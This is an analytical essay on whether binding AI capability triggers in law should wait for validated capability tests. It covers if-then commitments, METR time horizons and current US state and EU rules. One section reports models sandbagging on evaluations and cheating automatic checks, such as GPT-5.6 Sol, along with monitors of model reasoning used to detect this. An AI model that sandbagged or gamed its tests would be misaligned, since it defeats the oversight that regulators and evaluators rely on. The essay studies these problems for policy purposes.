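# Whether binding AI triggers should wait for better capability measurement

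## Triggers, indicators and the two positions

A binding AI trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that obliges a developer or a government to take a stated action once an AI model reaches a stated level of capability. Interest in such rules dates from about 2023. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, gain abilities quickly and unpredictably, and a few of those abilities, such as competent help with a biological weapon, could do enormous harm before anyone had time to legislate. A trigger lets people prepare for a dangerous ability without burdening models that lack it. But the tests for whether a model has the ability are new and disputed. Should legislators write triggers into law with the tests they have, or wait until researchers have validated better ones?

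Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the basic form of the idea in 2023 and set it out in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He called it an if-then commitment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay deployment or development if the mitigations are not ready. In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, specified safeguards must be in place before release. This is a commitment but not yet a trigger, because it describes a capability, and a rule needs a specific measurement of that capability.

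### The parts of a trigger

An indicator is the quantity or test result that a trigger depends on. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal one, in which evaluators would recruit reasonably talented people with some time and money but no relevant expertise, and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. They would give some of these people the model and compare their success with that of a control group. Because nobody can run this experiment, evaluators approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons work but use a harmless stand-in. They can have a human expert play a future model in chats with novices, use the transcripts to find where the novices get stuck, and turn those points into questions for a real model. Or they can give the model a quiz on chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper and was the usual method in 2024.

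The quiz is far easier than the task it stands for, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that does badly is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, provided the testers made a serious effort at elicitation (drawing out the model's best performance), but a model that does well may or may not be dangerous.

The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. Karnofsky's commitment refers to a "substantial chance" that a malicious actor would succeed. In a note to the Carnegie Endowment primer, he suggests a chance greater than 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. He offers the figure only as an example and does not derive it from anything.

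Measurement can be weak at the indicator, the threshold, or both. Suppose the ideal experiment provided a strong indicator, finding that 11 percent of novices succeeded with the model and 8 percent succeeded without it. A threshold of 10 percent success would be crossed, but a threshold of five percentage points above the control group would not. No further experiment could settle which threshold is right, because the choice depends on how much added risk people will accept. Companies have faced this problem. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI developers, reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons capabilities. Anthropic instead kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations.

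The reverse case is a precise threshold on a poor indicator. A rule triggered by a score of 80 percent on a multiple-choice biology quiz is exact, but the score may have little to do with whether a novice could build anything. Some developers lean this way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. If someone picked the quiz's pass mark because it looked high, the indicator and the threshold are both weak. The distinction matters when deciding whether to wait, because more research can improve an indicator, but a threshold also needs a decision about acceptable risk, which research alone will never supply.

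A buffer partly makes up for a doubtful indicator. The rule-maker sets the threshold low, so that the trigger fires when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is plainly there. This produces more false triggers on harmless models but fewer missed triggers on dangerous ones.

Under the action in Karnofsky's example, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the weapons advice out of it. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should neither release the model nor keep it. The action also creates a second measurement problem that is easy to overlook, because someone must judge whether the safeguards work. They usually do this by hiring a "red team" to attack the safeguards and approving them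 only if the attack fails.

A trigger also involves two parties, one that measures and one that enforces. The developer often does the measuring itself, though outside evaluators and government bodies do some of the testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine regulatory frameworks up to June 2026, records that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from five large developers before release. A trigger is binding, in the strict sense used here, only if someone other than the party bound can enforce it and the party bound cannot drop it alone. A company that tests its own model against its own threshold, and can rewrite that threshold at any time, has made a promise rather than a binding trigger, though the promise may be sincere and useful.

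### What exists in late 2026

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has sorted opinion about enforcement into three camps. Some want companies to make if-then commitments voluntarily. Others want governments to force companies to write and keep commitments, without dictating the content. A third group wants governments to write the commitments. Existing arrangements fit the same three categories, but are spread very unevenly across them.

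METR (2025) counted twelve companies that had published voluntary frontier safety policies by March 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under its policy as of 2024, for example, OpenAI graded each model's risk from "low" to "critical" and allowed itself to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation. The newest voluntary arrangement, a White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, is looser. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. In December the companies agreed to have external auditors by the end of the month and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor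 model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments specifies a capability that would require a company to act.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, belongs to the second camp. Under the statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing its capability thresholds and the mitigations tied to them, and must comply with it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. So if a company writes the weapons trigger into its framework and releases a model that meets the threshold without the safeguards, California can take it to court. But the company chooses the indicator, the threshold and the safeguards, and it may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The trigger is therefore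 binding only until the company changes it, although the company must still have a framework and follow it.

New York and Illinois have followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as using the same core template. New York's RAISE Act and most provisions of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, while the Illinois framework and audit duties take effect later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits are very useful because they can catch a company that ignores its own threshold, but the company still sets that threshold.

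The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must add a safety margin that allows for faults in testing, and may proceed only if they determine that the risk is acceptable. Chemical and biological weapons are on the Code's list of compulsory risks, so signatories cannot leave them out, but they do choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must choose in advance and so cannot loosen their tolerance when deciding whether to release a model. But the Code does let signatories update their frameworks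 if they explain the change and send the new version to the EU's AI Office. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Almost no enacted law reflects the third camp's position. None of these laws limits a model's release when it reaches a set test score for a named dangerous capability. The thresholds that legislators have set themselves are mostly amounts of training compute, a proxy for capability, and a developer that crosses one takes on process duties such as reporting and publishing. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, complained in mid-2026 that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.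 That is truer of the American statutes than of the European Code. CSIS found that the state bills that mirror industry practice became law, while the stricter ones failed. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted that Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework by September.

On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable, after Mythos had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The order was binding, but no statutory trigger had specified in advance which result on which test would lead to it, so Anthropic could not have looked up the threshold and planned for it.

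### The two positions

Those who favour waiting argue that nobody knows the error rates of the present tests, so a law that relies on one will hold back harmless models or give dangerous ones official clearance. They also argue that such a law will be hard to correct. Companies will organise their compliance around the test, legislatures will be slow to reopen the statute, and courts will still use the old test to define "safe" after researchers know better. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gave some support to this argument in its comments on a proposed framework that would leave CAISI to develop the tests later. It wrote that even weapons capabilities "lack agreed evaluation methods", and it pointed to a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, under which the meaning of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)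 concludes that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The opposing position is that tests mature only when something depends on them. Until then, few people have a reason to pay for a laboratory trial when a quiz is much cheaper, and a company that disputes a result loses nothing by leaving the dispute open. Once a release decision depends on the test, developers and regulators both have a motive to find and fix its faults. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued for releasing early and iterating, as the industry does with its products. Transformer warned that if legislators start work only when a model crosses the threshold, and then need another 24 months, the law may come too late.

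Some people fall between the two positions. Karnofsky wanted companies to adopt commitments early, but in the Carnegie Endowment primer he thought it "likely too early" for governments to prescribe specific ones. Transformer took much the same view, favouring a law that holds companies to their own commitments, which is roughly what California later enacted. Karnofsky also suggested that practices might be mature enough for formal standards in about two years, with regulation to follow. Those two years ended in September 2026. He made regulation conditional on maturity rather than a date, so the end of that period does not by itself show that regulation is due, but he plainly did not intend an indefinite wait.

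The two positions differ on three questions, the first of which is how harmful each kind of error would be. In the weapons example, a false trigger means delay and expensive safeguards for a harmless model, and perhaps the loss of an open release that would have benefited many people. A missed trigger could mean mass casualties. Someone who thinks the second harm is far greater than the first will accept a crude test, though less readily if it flags nearly every model.

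Waiting would lead to a better rule, after some delay, if researchers can validate tests in the laboratory with no rule in place. It would help very little if the effort and data needed to improve the tests appear only under a rule.

The last question is whether legislators and regulators revise early rules. A badly placed first threshold is only a nuisance if they move it within a year or two, but it is a serious mistake if it stays for twenty. The European Commission chapter calls for regular updates and suggests every two years. California's statute, in the AGORA text, provides for an annual review from January 2027. That review covers the definitions of who falls under the law, not the companies' capability thresholds, and it ends in a recommendation that the legislature can ignore.

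## What is immature about capability measurement

Capability tests are immature in at least seven ways, though critics of early triggers often treat these as one problem. Some produce false triggers, some produce missed triggers, and several produce both. Someone who fears missed triggers and can tolerate false ones, for instance, has good reason to worry about weak elicitation, but much less reason to worry about test tasks that are tidier than real work.

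Much of the best evidence comes from a single indicator, METR's time horizon, because METR publishes its methods and data and outsiders have criticized them in detail. Time horizon is relevant to the risks of AI systems that work on their own, but hardly relevant to biological weapons. Still, most of its faults could occur in any capability test.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives a model self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success condition that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the same tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The model makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's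 chance of success from the task's length:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. This function equals one half when its input is zero, which happens when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually finishes several times faster.

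The older task set, which METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page built partly on METR's data file, counts 31 that take people eight hours or more and only five that take sixteen or more. When METR (2026) introduced this set, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2. On METR's later fit, they have doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

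METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that the time horizon of frontier models doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. It was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

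The new set also contains open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and another in which models graded philosophical arguments. The models graded less well than people, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models are improving on such hard-to-score tasks too.

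Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that checkable tasks hard enough to challenge a model now take people days. If two specialists each attempted fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would need 3,200 hours of skilled labour before testing any model. Human performance also becomes a less useful baseline once models exceed it. The work that people still do clearly better requires judgement, and no program can mark it.

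### Tests that do not represent the danger

METR's tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. They need no knowledge of a particular company or code base, and a program checks the answers. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

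*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a harsher estimate, based on comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because Naam reconstructed one side of the comparison from index scores and the companies used different tasks. But the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own caveats. A trigger that relied on clean tasks would sometimes fire on a model that could not do the dangerous task in practice.

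The same fault can cause missed triggers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a real setting may allow approaches that the evaluators never tested. Their example is a language model that has also trained on genomic data and notices biological threats that people have overlooked. A test made of known threats would miss this ability, however well the evaluators ran it.

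### Weak elicitation and the missing upper bound

Capability tests show the least a model can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed if the testers used it better. Barnett and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example. On a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of a class of memory errors. Google researchers, in a project called Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71 percent of the errors at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A trigger with a threshold of 50 percent would not have been activated by the first test, even though the model's weights were the same in both.

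Weak elicitation therefore causes missed triggers but almost never false ones. More testing makes a missed trigger less likely, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing can establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out its best performance. Further training, better tools or a few examples in the prompt might still let the model succeed at a task it had failed. Barnett and Thiergart see this as a limit on any method that judges a model only by its observed behaviour.

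Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse. Testers who want to know whether criminals could use a model only need to be better than the criminals at finding dangerous uses, not to find everything the model can do. They can also have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to train the model further on the dangerous task. The exception is important for weapons triggers, which are largely about novices. It is weaker against a hostile state, and it mostly disappears if the developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, because attackers can then do whatever the testers did. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations of the time did not meet even this lower standard. The exception does not apply to an AI system acting on its own, since the system might use abilities that no tester had managed to elicit.

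The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar distinction early on, when it held that evaluation was too nascent a science to certify models as safe. Evaluators now have much more practice, but their conclusions in 2026 are still judgements based on incomplete evidence. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, and said that it was uncertain. These conclusions are useful advice to a regulator, but they fall far short of a test with known error rates.

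### Models that recognise tests, underperform or cheat

The testers in the CyberSecEval case were trying to get the best performance from a model that, as far as anyone knew, was not resisting. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This too leads to missed triggers. Testers can train the model on examples of the task so that it has to show what it can do, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where people have examples to give, which excludes attacks that no human has yet discovered.

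Evaluators can look at more than a model's test score. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist added to METR's confidence. This method depends on candid answers from the developer and on written reasoning that reflects how the model reaches its results. METR expected that extending this method to more capable models would take considerable work.

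The review also caught GPT-5 cheating many times. A model cheats when it satisfies the automatic check without properly doing the task, and this inflates the score, so it tends to cause false triggers. The effect can be huge. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated three different horizons from the same set of runs:

| How METR counted the cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
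|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a law had set a threshold of 40 hours, whether it applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how cheating was scored, which legislators would probably never have discussed. Counting cheating as failure is also an unsafe default, because the trigger could miss a model that cheated on tasks it could have done honestly.

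### Tests that top out and wide error intervals

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and described the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. METR's data file, as Metavert records it, gives a central estimate of about 17.4 hours and a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. With the same update, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set, so the central estimate for its strongest model was already above the range METR considered reliable.

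When models score near the maximum on a test, a trigger based on it can fail in two ways. If the threshold is above the test's range, the trigger may never fire, however capable the model. If the threshold is within the range, the trigger fires on every new model and no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. The biology quiz from the Carnegie Endowment primer also has the second problem. It was mainly useful for clearing models too weak to pass it, and it cannot clear any once they all pass.

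Wide intervals also cause both errors. At the newest doubling rate, the interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours spans nearly ten months of progress. If the threshold were 20 hours, nobody could say whether Mythos Preview was well past it or still months short of it. Legislators can choose which error to risk. A trigger that fires when the top of the interval crosses the threshold will catch more dangerous models and more harmless ones, and a trigger that fires only when the bottom does will catch fewer of both.

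The intervals are wide mainly because there are few long tasks. Another reason, which Ajeya Cotra of METR gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), is that METR more often has to guess how long humans take on long tasks instead of measuring it. The central estimates can also change. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its statistical method and revised the figure to about 12. With a threshold of 13 hours, the model would have been over the threshold in February but under it after the revision in March.

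*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the human times matter. METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person ordinarily differs from another, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for people who forecast AI progress, but it does not help a trigger much, because a trigger depends on the level a particular model has reached.

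### Whether a trigger needs a scale

More tasks and better human data would narrow the uncertainty intervals, but the result might still not measure how capable a model is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each extra unit represents the same amount of extra capability. Temperature has such a scale, but exam marks do not. It would be absurd to say that a student who scores 6 out of 10 is 50 percent better at maths than one who scores 4.

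Lewis describes two gaps, one between the score and the ability the test is supposed to measure, and another between that ability and what people care about. With only loose correlations across both gaps, the higher scorer is still probably better. But for the difference between two scores to show how much better, the relationships have to be almost exact, and for AI they are far from exact.

Lewis then goes through the main candidate measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 50 benchmarks into one number, using a formula much like METR's, in which a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The distances between models depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and other curves can fit the data equally well. Time horizon has a natural unit, but it rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes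 measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so a model's steady gains look explosive when expressed in human time.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated time horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for the models by the same amount. Difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

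This is a serious problem for claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down, but much less of one for a trigger, which only requires knowing whether a model is above or below one point. Lewis himself accepts that the ordering is still roughly right, and notes that people mostly use exam marks to rank candidates or decide who passes. A pass mark can work well without anyone knowing how much better one candidate is than another.

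The ranking of models by capability has to be accurate for the danger in question, near the threshold. A general index may rise because a model has improved at coding while its knowledge of biology has not improved, so a trigger for weapons risk needs a test of weapons-related capability. A ranking also doesn't show the point at which the danger begins, so someone has to determine that separately.

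The missing scale does the most harm when setting buffers. To set a threshold safely below the dangerous level, a rule-maker needs some idea of how far below is enough. One doubling of time horizon may be too small a margin, since Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after its predecessor with more than double the time horizon. A rule-maker could instead use an easier task as an early warning, but Barnett and Thiergart object that the easier ability may not appear first. Both abilities might arrive together, or the dangerous one might follow before the next scheduled test.

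Models also can't be ranked by capability unless developers use the same test in the same way, and at present developers choose their own indicators and thresholds. METR's time-horizon chart is a partial substitute, but METR has limited capacity and chooses the scaffolding separately for each model. Its May 2026 page had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Indices have gaps too, since most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, and their units can change. GPT-5's score on Epoch's index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed the scale. Without a common test, two equally capable models could get opposite results, because an easy test can cause a false trigger and a hard test can cause a missed one.

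### From a score to a probability of harm

Karnofsky's illustrative threshold was a 10 percent chance that a malicious person would succeed, but no test produces such a number. To get from a test score to a probability of harm, someone would have to estimate how much the model improves a novice's chance of success at each step, how many people would try, and how often safeguards or the police would stop them. There is no agreed method for this. Barnett and Thiergart explain that the difficulty begins with interpreting the score itself. A model that answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real attacks are not drawn from that set, so the score may not predict how well the model would do at them.

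An error anywhere in the chain can set the threshold too low, which causes false triggers, or too high, which causes missed ones. Validation is also limited because mass-casualty attacks are so rare that nobody will ever have data comparable to the thousands of days of weather that forecasters can check their probabilities against. Researchers can validate a quiz against a laboratory trial with novices, which would be a big improvement, but the trial is still a stand-in for the attack. Anyone who wants to wait for a validated measure of these dangers should therefore say which stand-in would be good enough.

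### Which faults research can cure

More money and effort should fix some of these faults. More long tasks and more human attempts would narrow the error intervals over the range the tasks cover. A common testing protocol requires agreement more than new research. METR's open-ended tasks and Epoch's tests on its own work show that evaluators can make tests more like real work, although people then have to do the marking. Laboratory trials could provide part of the evidence linking scores to harm. If these were the only faults, waiting a few years for better tests would be reasonable, provided someone paid for the research in the meantime.

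The other problems recur because the models keep changing. Suppose METR built a task set that was reliable up to 100 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models that now reach 27 hours would reach that limit in about seven months, and the intervals would widen again before then. Each new model may need new scaffolding to show its best performance, and testers again won't know whether they have found it. A method that exposes sandbagging or cheating in one model may fail on a more capable successor. New abilities can also create dangers that earlier tests did not cover.

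A legislature that waits for these faults to disappear will wait for as long as AI keeps improving. Supporters of waiting can fairly reply that a trigger adopted today would have the same faults, and that its test might be out of date before the law took effect. That is a strong reason not to write one named test permanently into a statute. But waiting for a finished measure would not solve the problem, because even a test that was excellent when the legislature voted would go out of date in the same way.

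## The case for waiting until measures are validated

Advocates of delay, few of whom ask for a perfect test, argue that a trigger based on a poor test does damage that a later, better-informed trigger would avoid. The trigger may fire on the wrong models, or stay in law after the reasons for it have gone. A false alarm may lead people to ignore later warnings. Developers may also change what they build or measure to avoid setting off the trigger.

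### Gathering evidence and refusing to regulate

People who call for evidence before rules can want different things. In a July 2025 paper in Science on evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 co-authors call for credible evidence that policymakers can act on. They want it to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technologies such as search engines already pose. The ideal weapons experiment in the Carnegie Endowment primer would use a control group to measure marginal risk.

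The co-authors do not ask legislators to wait for such evidence. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said policy should speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. Companies could have outsiders test their models before release and publish how much time and access the testers had. The law could protect researchers who test models in good faith. The Science paper also describes if-then rules favourably, on the ground that people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

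Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. He points out that decades of policy on computer systems already apply to AI, and that some past attempts to go further, such as putting back doors in cryptography, might have weakened security.

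Casado also defines marginal risk more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. His example is the internet worm. If a model doubled a novice's chance of producing a pathogen, it would clearly add marginal risk in Bommasani's sense, but it might not in Casado's, because bioterrorism is an old class of risk. Casado does not say what finding would be enough or who should pay for the research, so his condition could stay unmet indefinitely. Some critics suspect that such demands are meant to cause indefinite delay, but the arguments for waiting need an answer whatever the motive.

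Governments can make evidence-gathering compulsory before they set standards. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme for advanced AI within 90 days of enactment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violators. Under the text on congress.wiki, data from the tests would inform "evidence-based standards, regulatory options, guidelines, and governance mechanisms". Someone who wants no new rules could not support this bill, but someone who wants evidence first could, because it makes testing compulsory and leaves the standards until later.

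### Misfire

The misfire argument has three premises: the indicator tracks the danger poorly, the action is burdensome when applied to a harmless model, and people will treat a model that does not set off the trigger as safe.

The best-known advocate of waiting is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. Whether the bill applied depended on a model's cost and the computation used to train it.

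In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected, in effect, that this test would produce both missed triggers and false ones. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The bill also did not consider whether a system handled sensitive data, made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting, and it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

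Newsom was right that cost and computation are proxies, and that they don't measure how anyone uses a model. His claim about false security is weaker. California left small models just as unregulated without the bill, so the bill could have made people less safe only if somebody relaxed because of it, for example if a state agency stopped watching models below the bill's threshold. That is possible, but Newsom offered no evidence for it and no example of a small model that was as dangerous as the largest ones.

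How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the trigger requires. Suppose that five models in a hundred are dangerous, and a test catches four of them but also flags 19 harmless ones. Only four of the 23 flagged models are dangerous. Many people would accept such a test if a flag meant another month of testing, but hardly anyone would if it meant destroying the model and prosecuting its makers.

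The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence, an action close to the severe end of the range. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), also lists a "corporate death penalty."

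The ban also covers systems that are not superintelligent. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) identifies two of them: the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

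Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier developers have now, because existing systems already have these traits by the sponsors' own account. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

A press release is not a legal definition, so this does not settle what a court would decide. If automating AI research means doing all of it, the ban probably doesn't cover even Claude Mythos 5.2, since METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate the work, but if it means doing a substantial part, the ban clearly covers current models. The word "greatly" is also unclear. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with most of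 the acceleration due to the use of AI in research, but concedes that people could argue about whether a doubling is great. The trait of deceiving humans is even vaguer, because almost any fluent chatbot can mislead someone.

The traits concern real dangers, unlike the cost of a training run, but they lack an indicator and a threshold. Prosecutors and juries would have to supply both after the fact. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI has the opposite weakness. According to Stan, it would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is an exact threshold but only a proxy for danger.

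Some of the disagreement is not about measurement. The precursor traits work as a buffer, stopping development well before superintelligence, and Sanders wants to stop it now. "You hit the brakes," he said. He would not see it as a mistake if the ban covered existing frontier models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, though it is unlikely to pass Congress. A better test for hacking ability would show which models have it, but the two sides would still disagree about whether that justifies a ban.

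### Hardening

A threshold reflects what people knew when they chose it. The hardening argument is that this knowledge will change, legislators will not update the threshold when it does, and the outdated threshold will do harm in the meantime. Newsom made the first point when he called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wrote that any effective framework must keep pace with it. AEI and the Institute for Security and Technology gave reasons, described earlier, to doubt that statutes will keep pace.

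METR's time horizon shows how quickly models could reach the limit of a test that a law relies on. In March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about one hour, a legislature that wanted plenty of warning might have set a threshold of 16 hours. A model reached that threshold fourteen months later, and the law would have depended on a test that its makers no longer trusted above that level.

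An obsolete threshold may also survive because some groups defend it, even if nobody thinks it is right. Companies that have already paid to comply have little reason to make compliance easier for newcomers. Safety advocates may know that the threshold is badly placed and still fear that reopening the law would lead to a weaker one.

Legislators could answer this objection by writing the duty into law and letting an agency choose the test and the threshold, with that choice expiring unless the agency renews it. The Science paper similarly recommends that the criteria for deciding which developers carry which obligations come with a set process for updating them, and that they not rely absolutely on training compute or cost. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act follows this approach only in part. It would leave detailed safety rules to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, but the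 six precursor traits are in the bill itself.

Delegating the threshold to an agency carries a risk, because an agency that can correct it quickly can also loosen it quickly under pressure from a company or a president. People who fear weak enforcement more than obsolete rules may reasonably prefer a number that is hard to change. Any binding rule becomes harder to change, and developers have little reason to prepare for a rule that a regulator can drop at any moment.

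### Lost credibility

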